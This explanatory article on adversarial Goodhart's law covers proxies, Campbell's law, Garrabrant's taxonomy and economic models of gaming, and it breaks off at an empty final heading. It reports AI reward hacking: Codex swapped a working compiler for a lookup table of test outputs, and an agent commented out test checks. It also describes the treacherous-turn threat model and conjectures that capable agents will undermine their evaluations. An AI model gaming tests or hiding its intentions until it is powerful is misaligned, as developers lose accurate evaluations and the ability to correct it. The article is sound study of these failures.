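# Adversarial Goodhart: why cooperative and competitive scoring of AI systems can both be gamed

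## What a proxy is and how optimising it goes wrong

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control something. It comes from monetary economics, but it applies wherever a number stands in for something hard to measure. AI developers constantly use such numbers to train models, compare them and decide which to release. In adversarial Goodhart, the number fails because another party knows how it works and responds to it.

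Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, are a clear example. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked such agents to build large pieces of software, including a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a machine can run. The agents could see one set of tests and revise their code until it passed. A second, hidden set covered only what the written specification required, but each of its tests used several features at once.

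In one run, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The new submission looked up each program in the table and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, chose between candidates by their visible score, so it selected the table over the compiler.

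The goal here was a working C compiler. A goal is whatever the maker of a score wants, and usually nobody can measure it directly. A proxy is a measurable quantity that takes the goal's place, here the share of visible tests passed. Every score is a proxy. The scorer is the person, body or program that sets the score and acts on it, here the researchers together with AIDE. Codex was the scored party. Its lookup table is an example of gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal. When an AI system games the signal that trains or tests it, researchers call this reward hacking.

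In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman similarly say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. In one of their examples, an agent passed its tests by commenting out the checks. Developers often use the same tests for training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how they reward coding models for passing a test suite, so a flaw in the tests can affect both what a model learns and how it ranks.

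Tricks like the lookup table were rare in the SpecBench runs. A more common failure appeared on a database-building task, where one agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It failed the rest because the agent had written separate code for each command and the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues count the difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking, but they say this agent did not hack deliberately. They also concede that the hidden tests are finite and cannot certify a program as correct, so the hidden pass rate is still a proxy, though a better one.

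### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, traces the law to one of them, "Problems of Monetary Management". Goodhart's own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the sentence as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern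 reworded it in 1997 into the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American social scientist Donald Campbell noted the problem independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's law, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), states that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". In one of Campbell's cases, a schools experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on it.

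Goodhart's sentence describes a statistical relationship without specifying what breaks it or whether anyone is worse off. Campbell's implies that people have something at stake, and adds that the damage spreads from the indicator to the work it is meant to measure. In Texarkana, the test stopped showing what pupils knew, and the teaching also got worse.

The two are closer than their wording suggests, though. Goodhart attributes the collapse partly to those being controlled, who now have a reason to meet the target. He adds that the authorities also want to report success and may overlook manipulation they can see, so a scorer is not always neutral. The later *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) focuses on manipulation, modelling people who alter the inputs to a prediction rule after a developer has fitted it to honest data.

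### Three failures that need no second party

AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Three of them can make a scorer's proxy fail even when no other agent is involved.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the score. Write the score as M = G + N, where G is the goal and N is noise, and suppose that G and N are independent and follow the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A scorer finds a candidate with M = 3. The two parts add up to 3 and nothing distinguishes them statistically, so each has an expected value of 1.5. Half of the score, on average, is luck. If both are normally distributed (the bell curve) but their variances differ, the expected goal is

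E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)).

With noise of variance 4, the best estimate of G from the same score of 3 would be only 0.6. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball skill. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse than the best professional at the time Garrabrant wrote, who was 6 feet 3.

This failure can be harmless. In the normal case, the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected goal, so the scorer should pick that candidate but expect its goal value to be lower than its score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a scorer that raises the score threshold and keeps only the candidates above it. If the goal is normally distributed and varies more than the noise, the expected goal of the remaining candidates keeps growing in proportion to the threshold,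 even though the correlation between score and goal among them fades towards zero. They call this the benign form of the law.

Optimising a proxy stops being benign when large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extreme errors are more frequent than extreme values of the goal, a very high score most likely reflects a very large error. Choosing more strictly then brings no further benefit, and in some cases selects worse candidates. They give a rough calculation for such errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, which would be considered excellent in most fields, a scorer should select no fewer than about the top half of candidates. Taking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of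 0.99995.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme scores. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant points out that Wadlow would have struggled to play basketball, however closely height and skill are linked among other people. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A scorer may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, leaving out effects that are tiny there but large elsewhere. Or the rule may be correct within the observed range, but conditions may differ beyond it. Garrabrant's remedy is to choose an option with a high score, but not one far outside the range in which the scorer learned to trust the proxy. Regressional error, which is present in any imperfect score, has no such remedy.

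Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that does not advance the goal. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and starts practising basketball. Height is the goal and basketball skill is the proxy. Practice improves skill but does not increase height, because height affects skill and skill does not affect height. Picking skilled players out of a crowd would still find tall people. The failure appears only when someone acts on the proxy instead of selecting by it, which is how Garrabrant distinguishes causal failure from the other kinds.

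### When another party responds

A teacher who changes pupils' grades also breaks the link between grades and learning. If the teacher is the scorer, they have spoiled only their own measure, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as causal failure. If someone else uses the grades to make decisions, the same act falls under the fourth mechanism.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party, with its own aims, responds to a proxy in a way that breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. That party can exploit any of the failures above by seeking out favourable errors, pushing the score into a range where it is a poor measure of the goal, or raising the score in ways that don't advance the goal.

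In Garrabrant's basketball example of adversarial Goodhart, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. Their lies are measurement errors, like the noise N, but they aren't random, because people lie when it helps them. The calculation that gave 1.5 assumed that nobody was choosing the errors.

Adversarial Goodhart can happen without an enemy. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill and collect it. The breeders need not have wished the authorities any harm, but the reward gave them an interest in the count of dead snakes. Something similar may be true of coding agents. Gui argues that models which hunt for an answer instead of working it out learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. If so, the scorer's own incentives gave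 the models the aim that now undermines the score.

### Cooperative and competitive scoring

Under cooperative scoring, the parties all gain when the score rises. For example, several coding agents might each write part of a program and all receive the whole program's pass rate as their reward. Similarly, several forecasting models might share a single score for their pooled prediction.

Under competitive scoring, one party's gain is another's loss. A company scores coding agents this way when it tries several on the same tasks and buys only the best one. Public rankings also make developers compete, because one can move up only if another moves down. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the AI security start-up Gray Swan published a ranking in December 2026 that orders models by how often they reward hack,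 from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

"Cooperative" and "competitive" describe who gains when a score changes. Neither implies that anyone cares about the goal. If one agent in a team fakes its part of the tests, the team's pass rate rises and its teammates gain too. The two arrangements can also overlap, as when a developer's agents share a team score while the developer competes in a public ranking.

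The word "partner" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a developer and a partner build the C compiler together, and both gain when the visible pass rate goes up.

A partner who knows and shares the goal would discard the lookup table and keep the genuine compiler, even though the compiler scores 53% and the lookup table scores 97%. The partner might also warn the developer that the tests are easy to game.

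A partner who shares the goal of a working compiler but sees only the two pass rates, and none of the code, would choose the table in good faith. This partner would reverse the choice after seeing the code or the hidden results of 43% and zero.

A partner who shares only the score, and not the goal, benefits from the 97% whatever the program does. Telling this partner more about the goal changes nothing, and telling them more about the tests makes the problem worse, because the table depends on knowing which programs the tests contain. The cobra breeders were partners like this. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of them, the reward adds the scorer's metric to whatever the breeders already wanted. The breeders then find a cause of the metric that the scorer had not accounted for, in this case breeding cobras.

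When honest work is the easiest way to pass the tests, all three partners may submit the same program and get the same score. Hard tasks reveal more about how they differ. Gui gave frontier coding models problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. The models still tried to recover it, but their attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so a scorer who had watched them only on easy ones would have seen little of this behaviour.

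## How another party's choices break a score

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's model of adversarial Goodhart describes the aim of someone like the basketball player who lies about their height. A scorer has a goal, V, and selects for a proxy, U. Another agent (a person, a company or an AI system) has a different goal, W. Garrabrant assumes that V and W depend on the same limited resources, so more of one means less of the other. An agent who knows that the scorer selects for high U has a reason to make high U coincide with high W. If they succeed, the scorer selects cases where V is low.

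In an earlier version, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant describes a company that wants a working product (V) and rewards its programmers for writing many lines of code (U). One programmer wants to collect the salary without working (W), so they write a script that generates random, useless lines. The number of lines may have been a fair sign of effort before the company rewarded it, because nobody had a reason to fake it.

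The scorer first settles on a rule, U. The agent learns U and changes the options before the scorer selects from them. The scorer either doesn't know about the agent or doesn't allow for the agent's goals.

Garrabrant applies the same model to a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The goal is a system that does what people want indefinitely, and the proxy is good behaviour in training, while the system is too weak to take over. A system with other plans has a reason to behave well in training, and its record there could look the same as that of a system without them.

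### Campbell's law and the cobra effects

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart according to whether the scorer offers the agent an incentive. In what they call adversarial misalignment, the scorer offers none and may not know that the agent has a stake in the result. The agent selects among possible states of the world, knowing which metric the scorer will later use to select among those that remain.

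Their main example of this is a model of Campbell's law. G_R and M_R are the scorer's goal and metric, and G_A and M_A are the agent's:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

X is the part of the scorer's metric, M_R, that does not reflect the scorer's goal. The agent chooses its own metric, M_A, after seeing M_R, and keeps the states where G_A × X is high, which means the agent's goal, G_A, and X are both strongly positive or both strongly negative. The scorer then selects for high M_R, which favours positive X and discards most of the states where both are negative. The remaining states are mostly ones where the agent's goal is high. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, reuses the model under the name "adversarial optimization theft" and calls the agent's choice of metric purely parasitic, because it would be useless to the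 agent if the scorer did nothing.

The scorer can lose even if the two goals don't conflict. Keeping states where the product is high favours large positive and large negative values of X. That makes the noise in M_R more variable, so a high M_R is weaker evidence of a high G_R.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that if X is normally distributed with mean μ, the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over all states and becomes positive among those the scorer selects. The first part is true only if μ is zero. When X is independent of G_A,

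Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² × X] − E[G_A] × E[G_A × X] = μ × Var(G_A).

The mean affects whether anyone could notice the agent's plan in advance. The agent's metric is uncorrelated with their goal until the scorer acts only if the mean is zero. If the mean is not zero, someone who studied the full set of states could find the correlation beforehand.

In the cobra effects, the scorer moves first by offering a reward, which changes the agent's goal from G_A0 to G_A0 + M_R. The scorer knows the agent will try to raise the metric, and wants it to, but doesn't know every way it could do so. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the metric, such as by breeding cobras for the bounty. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among what already exists. For example, if bounty hunters caught snakes only in remote forests where cobras were plentiful, they would deliver many wild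 cobras but leave the towns no safer.

The bounty story is probably false, but the models don't depend on it. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian organisation, describes the story as a long-running myth that began as a colonial rumour.

### An example with eight states

An agent can ruin a score without changing any of the averages a scorer might check. Suppose, for example, that a company chooses among software projects, each with three features, S, X and A, that can be +1 or −1. S is +1 if the design is sound. X is +1 if the code is long. A is +1 if the programmer was idle and −1 if they worked hard, so A is the programmer's gain. All eight combinations are equally likely. The company scores each project as M = S + X, but it wants sound designs and hard work, so a project's true value to the company is V = S − A.

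| S | X | A | Score M = S + X | True value V = S − A | A × X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

The company picks projects with M = 2. The two states with that score have true values of 0 and 2, so it gets an average V of 1. A random choice would give an average of 0, so the score is useful, though crude. M and V have only S in common, so their covariance is Var(S) = 1. Each has a variance of 2, which makes the correlation 1/2.

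Now the programmer removes the four states where A × X is −1, which only requires a habit of padding the code when idle and keeping it short when working. Of the four states that remain, only the first row of the table has M = 2, and its V is 0. The company sees the same top score as before but gets nothing for it. In all four remaining states either M or V is zero, and both still average zero, so the correlation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.

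Before and after the change, V and M each equal 2 in a quarter of the states, 0 in half and −2 in a quarter, so each averages 0. The programmer is still idle half the time. A company that monitored the averages of score, value and idleness would find no difference.

Different projects now get the top score. The programmer used to be idle on half of the projects the company picked, and is now idle on all of them. To notice the change, the company would have to measure V directly on the projects it picked, and it adopted the score to avoid doing that.

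A × X serves as the agent's metric in the Campbell's law model, and X has mean zero. Across all eight states, A × X is uncorrelated with A. But when M = 2, X is always +1, so A × X equals A.

### A scorer who expects manipulation

The company might have done better by anticipating the programmer's response. Hennessy and Goodhart model a scorer who can anticipate such responses. The scorer publishes a rule for predicting an outcome from a person's data, as a lender might with a credit score. People know the rule and can inflate their data at a cost the scorer knows.

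In the simplest case, the rule gives one input a weight of β, and inflating that input by an amount a has a cost of c × a²/2. Inflation raises the prediction by β × a, so a person does best by choosing a = β/c, which adds β²/c to their prediction. If β is 2 and c is 4, everyone inflates the input by 0.5, which adds one point to their prediction at a cost of 0.5. Hennessy and Goodhart call the extra point Goodhart bias.

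Everyone gains the same point here, so the average score is wrong but the ranking is right. In the eight-state example, the ranking was worthless even though the averages were right. A uniform error is also easy to fix, because a scorer who knows how much effort it takes to inflate the data can subtract one point from everyone's prediction. People will continue to inflate their data, since anyone who stopped would end up a point too low. The predictions are accurate again, but everyone spends 0.5 in effort for no gain. The scorer spends none of this effort, and Hennessy and Goodhart show that a scorer who cares only about accuracy chooses rules that lead to more wasted effort than a social planner would accept.

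This correction depends on people being alike. Hennessy and Goodhart mention related work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ and the scorer cannot remove the bias. If some people can inflate their data more easily than others, they move up the ranking, and subtracting the same amount from everyone leaves them there.

The scorer also doesn't have to commit first. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) examines prediction rules when people change their data in response, and finds that who leads depends on how often each side updates. A scorer who rarely changes the rule leads and people adapt to it, but one who revises it faster than people can adapt is effectively following them. In the simple models it tested, letting people lead could leave both sides better off. The analysis assumes that people adapt at a fixed speed, but if they can choose their speed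 too, the two sides may compete over who leads.

### How an adversary uses the other failures

Manheim uses the term adversarial optimisation for deliberately exploiting another party's errors. The victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system. The opponent understands the victim's model better, and picks cases where the model performs badly or its errors help the opponent. Chess programs can do this by learning which openings a particular rival plays worst.

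An opponent can exploit ordinary noise by making it larger, without falsifying any reading. In Manheim's model of "goal poisoning", the victim wants a high value of x but sees only a noisy reading of it. The amount of noise depends on a second variable, y, which the victim ignores. The opponent wants x to be low and can see y, so they steer the victim towards cases where y is large and the readings are noisier. The extra noise lowers the value of x that the victim can expect from a high reading. In the earlier calculation, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 cut the expected value of the goal at a score of 3 from 1.5 to 0.6.

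Causal failure lets an opponent change the score while leaving the goal unchanged or harming it. Some electricity grids use an optimisation program with public criteria to set output and prices. Manheim says that the energy company Enron legally manipulated prices in such a market by strategically planning maintenance of its plants and power lines. Enron could do this because it knew how the program would respond.

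Extremal failure makes the agent's task much smaller, because a scorer who picks only the highest scores never acts on the rest, so the agent can ignore them too. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that an adversary can manipulate a few states with extreme scores more easily than all of them. An example in *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* shows how few may be enough. In it, U takes each whole number from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability, and V equals U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The correlation between them is about 0.994, which would be excellent for any real test, yet a scorer who picks the highest U gets the lowest possible V. The example has no adversary, but one who controlled that single case out of 1,001 would control the outcome.

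The same is true in the eight-state example. Suppose the programmer can remove only one state, the one with a sound design, long code and hard work. The company gets a V of 0 when it picks M = 2, as it did when the programmer removed four states. The correlation between M and V falls only to 0.3, so the score still looks informative. This version is slightly easier to detect, because the average V over the remaining seven states drops from 0 to about −0.29. With thousands of states and only a few at the top, the drop would be too small to notice.

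A scorer could look for a proxy whose extremes nobody can control. Garrabrant suggests choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it very hard. Suppose a scorer searches for a plan to reach Mars. If the search is complicated, an adversary might slip in a plan that builds a superintelligence, which gets the scorer to Mars but also kills them. If speed is the only criterion, anything extra might slow the plan down, and a faster plan without it would win. Garrabrant warns that this approach is not a good one, because the fastest rocket might accelerate too hard for anyone on board to survive, so the scorer would avoid the adversary but risk extremal failure. Garrabrant also suggests keeping the proxy secret, which might work against ordinary people but probably not against a superintelligence.

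Small trials are unlikely to expose an adversary, for two reasons that Demski and Garrabrant give in *Embedded Agency* (2019). First, adversaries have an incentive to wait until testing is over before they manipulate anything. Second, the scorer's own search can produce adversaries. A large enough set of possible programs or plans will include some that act adversarially, and a weak search may not find them. A scorer can therefore face adversarial Goodhart even if no outsider knows about the score.

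### False and filtered evidence

Many scorers learn their rule from data, so an opponent can influence the evidence before the scorer has a rule. Manheim calls supplying false evidence "input spoofing" and hiding true evidence "input filtering."

Financial markets show how adversarial optimisation differs from spoofing and filtering. A trader can make real trades that start a price movement, wait for other traders' programs to follow it, and profit from the result. Manheim counts this as adversarial optimisation, because the price really did change and the victims misread why. A trader who places orders that were never real offers and quickly cancels them is spoofing, which is illegal. A trader who moves genuine deals to a private exchange so that others can't see them is filtering.

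Sellers can manipulate online ratings in similar ways. They can post false reviews or discourage their least satisfied customers from writing reviews. In the second case, every published review is honest, so checking for fakes would find nothing.

The programmer in the eight-state example was filtering too. Every remaining project was real, and the company calculated every score correctly. The company was misled because no projects that combined long code with hard work remained. Manheim notes that filtering can have effects similar to those of spoofing in systems where nobody can fabricate data.

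Some learning systems choose their own data by searching for the examples that seem most informative. An opponent can also fool these systems, by planting misleading examples where they are likely to search. An opponent with access to the scorer's computers can change the stored answers or the reward directly, which Manheim calls goal co-option. The coding agent that commented out the checks in its own tests did something close to this.

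In all of these, an opponent gains from the victim's error. Manheim's list also includes accidental steering and coordination failure, in which parties damage each other's results without meaning to.

### Whether adversarial Goodhart is a useful category

These cases have little in common on the surface. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. It also points out that Garrabrant defines regressional and extremal failure by statistical relationships but adversarial failure by the presence of an agent. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything.

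The post's author partly withdraws both objections. They accept that a mixture of definitions may be the best anyone can do, and that adversarial Goodhart is a useful category, though they still want to subdivide it. They suggest separating incentives whose best outcome is wrong from incentives that push in the wrong direction along the way. In one of their examples, an AI agent was learning to navigate a room. Penalties were common, rewards were hard to reach, and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave at once.

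This agent was not obviously an adversary, since its only aim was its reward. It still fits the cobra formula, with G_A0 set to zero. Manheim and Garrabrant's subdivisions therefore cover more than the critic suggests, but only by counting a system with no prior goals as another party, which stretches the meaning of "adversarial" considerably.

The same critic doubts that regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, because a noisy measure is imperfect before people select by it and may not get worse when they do. This objection doesn't apply to adversarial failure, which Garrabrant considers the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation.

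Manheim answered in the comments that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This explains the mixed definitions, because "adversarial" describes why a failure happens, while the other labels describe what happens. He thereby also concedes that adversarial Goodhart adds no new statistical pattern.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness* classifies failures by whether the scorer was wrong about which things affect which, how they do so, or how much randomness is involved. It treats adversarial Goodhart as "just a special case" of the environment changing after the scorer learns about it and before the scorer acts.

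The best reply to the complaint about mixed definitions is that this change depends on the rule the scorer chose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictions that alter what they predict. It uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with settings θ. In ordinary statistics D does not vary with θ, but in adversarial Goodhart it does, because people see the rule and respond to it.

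A scorer whose environment has changed for unrelated reasons can collect new data, fit a new rule and expect it to work for a while. But if the old rule caused the change, the new rule will change the environment again. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this cycle of retraining. When responses to the rule are smooth enough, the cycle can settle on a rule that is the best one for the data it produces, though a different rule might have done better on the data it would have produced.

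The statistical version is still too broad by itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then fills with traffic as drivers follow the advice. D depends on θ here too, but nobody is manipulating anything. Adversarial Goodhart differs because the data shift in the direction that benefits the agent, especially among the cases the scorer is likely to pick. To predict that shift, a scorer needs to know what the agent wants, what they can change and how much effort or money each change would take. Data from before the agent knew about the score can't supply this information, which is a good reason to keep the agent in the definition.

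## Why a willing worker still distorts an incomplete score

If a score counts only part of a job, a worker can distort it without faking or hiding anything, by moving effort to that part. Teachers whose pay depends on test results might drop lessons in writing and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. Critics of such pay were already making this argument when *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned it into a general model.

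One economic model was built to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when their employer has a good measure of output. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can add a bonus for whatever it measures. The worker enjoys working up to a point and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. On a fixed wage, the worker stops at that point and doesn't mind how their attention is divided, so they are willing to follow the employer's preference.

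One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether they are courteous or attentive to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The builder doesn't mind which of these they spend an hour on, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives them a reason to take every hour away from careful work. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner values punctuality and can measure it.

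The result is less extreme when tasks don't compete so directly. If the employer measures one task exactly and can't measure the other, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂ × s,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If both values are 1 and an hour of test drill displaces half an hour of writing lessons, the rate should be 0.5. If drill makes writing easier to teach, s is negative and the rate should be above 1.

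Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks for strong bonuses and another does the rest for weaker ones. Their model predicts that employers will prefer staff on a fixed wage to independent contractors when output is hard to measure. This fits the field studies they cite, in which electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents on commission when the firms found individual sales hard to measure.

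### The same result for AI systems

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems trained on a score. Their four axioms are that the output has several qualities (N), that the evaluation covers only K of them, that the system's effort responds to the evaluation, and that total effort is limited.

They then assume that the system divides its effort as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

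- scored quality: λ × rᵢ + (1 − λ) × wᵢ
- unscored quality: (1 − λ) × wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the true value of quality i to the developer, rᵢ is its weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the goal, drives the system's behaviour. More effort always improves a quality, but with diminishing returns.

By their Proposition 1, the system puts less effort into unscored qualities than the developer would want, which lowers the total value. If the best plan already gives a quality no effort, its share can't fall further. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true value, which is 1 − λ for unscored qualities and always higher for scored ones. At the best division of effort, moving a little from one quality to another brings no gain. So if an unscored quality received more effort than the developer's ideal, every scored quality would have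 to receive more too, because its relative weight is higher. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

Suppose a coding agent divides one unit of effort between correctness and readability. The company values them equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The company scores only correctness, with a reward weight of 1. The effective weights are then 1 for correctness and 1 − λ for readability, and the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. If λ is 0.5, the squares are 1 and 0.25, so the agent spends 0.8 of its effort on correctness and 0.2 on readability.

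| Weight on the score (λ) | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Measured correctness | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.743 | 1.412 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.894 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.095 |

The company sees correctness rise in every row, but it loses 5% of total value when λ is 0.5 and 23% when λ is 0.9. The agent never cheats, and all its work on correctness is real. Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, but it is much milder than replacing a compiler with a lookup table.

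### How much depends on the premises

The distortion disappears when λ is 0, because the partner then acts only on the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom found the same in their model, where a worker whose interests coincide with the employer's needs no incentive pay. Proposition 1 therefore covers only partners who give the score at least some weight.

Wang and Huang regard their axioms as undeniable, since a system that ignored its evaluation could not be trained. But a system can respond to a score during training by learning the goal behind it, which would lower λ. Wang and Huang treat λ as a fact about behaviour, which a developer can estimate by comparing what the system does with and without evaluation. The axioms don't determine the size of λ, which strongly affects the loss. At 0.1, the agent in the example loses barely a thousandth of the total value. The loss also shrinks when qualities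 improve together, for instance if careful reasoning makes code both more correct and easier to read.

Wang and Huang also propose a way to predict distortions before release. Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model (a program that scores outputs during training) responds to each quality. Their distortion index is a quality's effective weight divided by its true value. They state that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value, which makes the index less than 1. The coding example contradicts this. If the reward weight on correctness drops to 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the index for correctness is 0.95, yet correctness still gets 0.78 of the effort instead of the ideal 0.5. A quality's share of effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, and the index for readability is only 0.5.

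### Whether coverage falls as agents gain tools

A fifth axiom concerns agents that combine tools, such as a web browser and a program for running code. Each tool adds a quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Some fraction α of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. With T tools there are at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

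qualities. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator who can afford five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities in the small system but only 10% in the large one. Proposition 2 generalises this: coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T².

This argument holds only if α stays constant. If each new tool works with only a few of the others, the number of relevant pairs grows in step with the number of tools, and so can the number of checks. The argument also assumes that each quality requires its own check, but a single task that uses ten tools exercises all 45 pairs at once. Software testers already reduce the number of tests with covering arrays, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes as test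 suites designed to cover every combination of a chosen number of settings. These tests are less informative, however, because a failure doesn't show which pair caused it.

Wang and Huang reply that an overall score for a whole task covers only one dimension because it is only one number, but one number can reflect many qualities. If the company rewarded its coding agent for the sum of correctness and readability, both would have an effective weight of 1 and the agent would split its effort evenly, whatever the value of λ. The hard part is finding a number that weighs everything correctly.

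Wang and Huang state in the last part of Proposition 2 that distortion grows as coverage falls, but they base this on Proposition 1, which shows only that some distortion exists. In the earlier square-root example, now with 100 equally valued qualities, λ at 0.5 and a reward weight of 1 on each scored quality, the company loses 5.1% of the possible value if it scores 50 qualities. It loses 0.5% if it scores just one, because one small reward can't attract much effort. With a reward weight of 100 on that single quality, it would lose 80%. So low coverage is dangerous when the score measures less of the job but remains a strong incentive.

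A developer could test the prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities it isn't scored on. The nearest evidence is from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models a fixed set of tools and varied the tasks. On the harder versions, a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model exploited flaws in the evaluation more often. For OpenAI's o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. This suggests that agents game evaluations more when honest work takes longer, but it doesn't show what additional tools would do.

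### A conjecture about damaging the evaluation

So far the worker has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime and contrast it with a Campbell regime, in which an agent spends some of its resources making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that agents switch to the Campbell regime once their capability passes a threshold. A weak agent gains most by working, because its first units of effort are very productive, but a strong agent has used up the best returns from work and may gain more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture a "capability trap" just above the threshold, where a more capable agent leaves the developer worse off.

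They present both ideas as unproven. They have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps growing with capability, which a single threshold would require. In Proposition 1 of their main model, an agent loses reward when one of its qualities stops being scored, so it has no reason to reduce coverage. The conjecture adds a separate payoff from gaming that grows with capability, but they do not derive this payoff from the model.

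A related result does have a proof, though in a different model where the agent does not attack the evaluation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. With a simpler proxy, an agent of limited capability can still improve on the status quo, provided the proxy helps to tell better policies from worse ones. More capability can therefore make a useful proxy harmful even without an attack on the evaluation.

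### When a proxy cannot be gamed

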